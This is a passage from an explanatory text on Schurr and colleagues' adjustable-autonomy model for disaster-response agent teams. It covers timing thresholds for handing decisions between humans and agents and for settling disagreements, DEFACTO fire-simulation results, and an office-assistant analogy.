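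They also changed how the model handles time. The delay MDP divided time into steps, which suited meetings. In a fire, seconds matter, so the steps would have to be short, which makes the model very large. A 20-second decision with seven possible states needs 280 combinations of state and time with half-second steps, and 14,000 with steps of a hundredth of a second. Longer steps would keep the model small, but the agent might miss the right moment to act. The new model instead gives each state a value that varies continuously with the time left.

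#### How much time a disagreement is worth

Schurr and colleagues first calculated policies for a small test problem with six agents. The rewards represented buildings saved out of ten. An agent's decision was worth 6 if the human agreed with it and 5 if not. A human's decision was probably worth 7.5 if the agents agreed and 6 if not. The published text gives these last two numbers the other way round, but then settling a disagreement would lower the reward. Each side had an even chance of making a decision that the other accepted. Settling a disagreement took nine seconds on average, with a standard deviation of five.

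Under the resulting policy, a person who has control should try to make the decision when more than 3.6 seconds remain, and otherwise hand it to the agents. If the person disagrees with the agents' decision, the team should try to resolve the disagreement only when at least 14.8 seconds remain.

A rough calculation explains the longer time. Carrying out the disputed decision is worth 5 points. Settling the dispute is worth 6 if it succeeds before the deadline and nothing otherwise, so it is worth trying only if the chance of finishing in time is better than 5 in 6. With the assumed durations, the chance reaches that level after about 14 seconds, and the team needs a little longer to carry out the decision.

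#### Tests in the fire simulation

In the DEFACTO tests, the agents objected to a decision that a simulated human had already made. Half of these objections were assumed to be useful. After 8.7 seconds, the fires would spread to neighbouring buildings and become uncontrollable. Schurr and colleagues compared their policy with two fixed rules, always accepting the human's decision and always rejecting it, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

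They repeated the comparison under five assumptions about how long a disagreement takes to settle. For each assumption, the last column shows the calculated chance of settling the disagreement before the fires spread.

| Average time to settle (seconds) | Standard deviation | Chance of settling it within 8.7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Almost 100% |
| 6 | 4 | 75% |
| 9 | 5 | 48% |
| 12 | 6 | 29% |
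| 12 | 2 | 5% |

The new policy saved more buildings than either fixed rule. Its advantage shrank as disagreements took longer to settle. It may have been smallest in the last case, but Schurr and colleagues still report a statistically significant difference there (p = 0.016).

The improvement in the first case is easy to believe, because the team nearly always has time to find out whose decision is better. The other four cases are more puzzling. With the rewards from the test problem, trying to change a human decision worth 6 into one worth 7.5 makes sense only if the chance of success is above 80%. In those four cases, the policy should have accepted the human's decision and done no better than always accepting it. The simulation may have used different rewards, but the published description does not explain the difference.

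A program played the human in these tests, which made repeated runs possible but left out how people react when an agent objects to their decision. A real commander might give in too easily, or become annoyed and ignore later objections that were right. The tests also began after the human had decided, so they did not examine when the agents should ask or take back control.

#### A second question for a late user

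The same idea could have helped Friday. Suppose a user replies at 2:55 that they will arrive by 3:15, but GPS shows them 30 miles away in heavy traffic. The delay MDP would move the meeting to 3:15. An agent with a step for settling disagreements could first show the user its estimate and suggest 4:00.

Even a user with a Palm might answer a second question quickly. Replies took an hour on average, but someone who has just answered is probably still looking at the device.

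But the agent may also be wrong to object, because the GPS reading could be out of date or the user could be planning to join by telephone. The fire model has no penalty for interrupting the human, which is reasonable during a fire. An office agent would need one, or it would dispute its user's answers too often.

The disaster model kept the office system's approach to teamwork almost unchanged. Schurr and colleagues used general teamwork rules like those of STEAM, because calculating a joint policy for every agent would have taken far too much computation. An agent that detected a disagreement committed the whole team to settling it, so two agents could not start separate arguments with the commander about the same decision.
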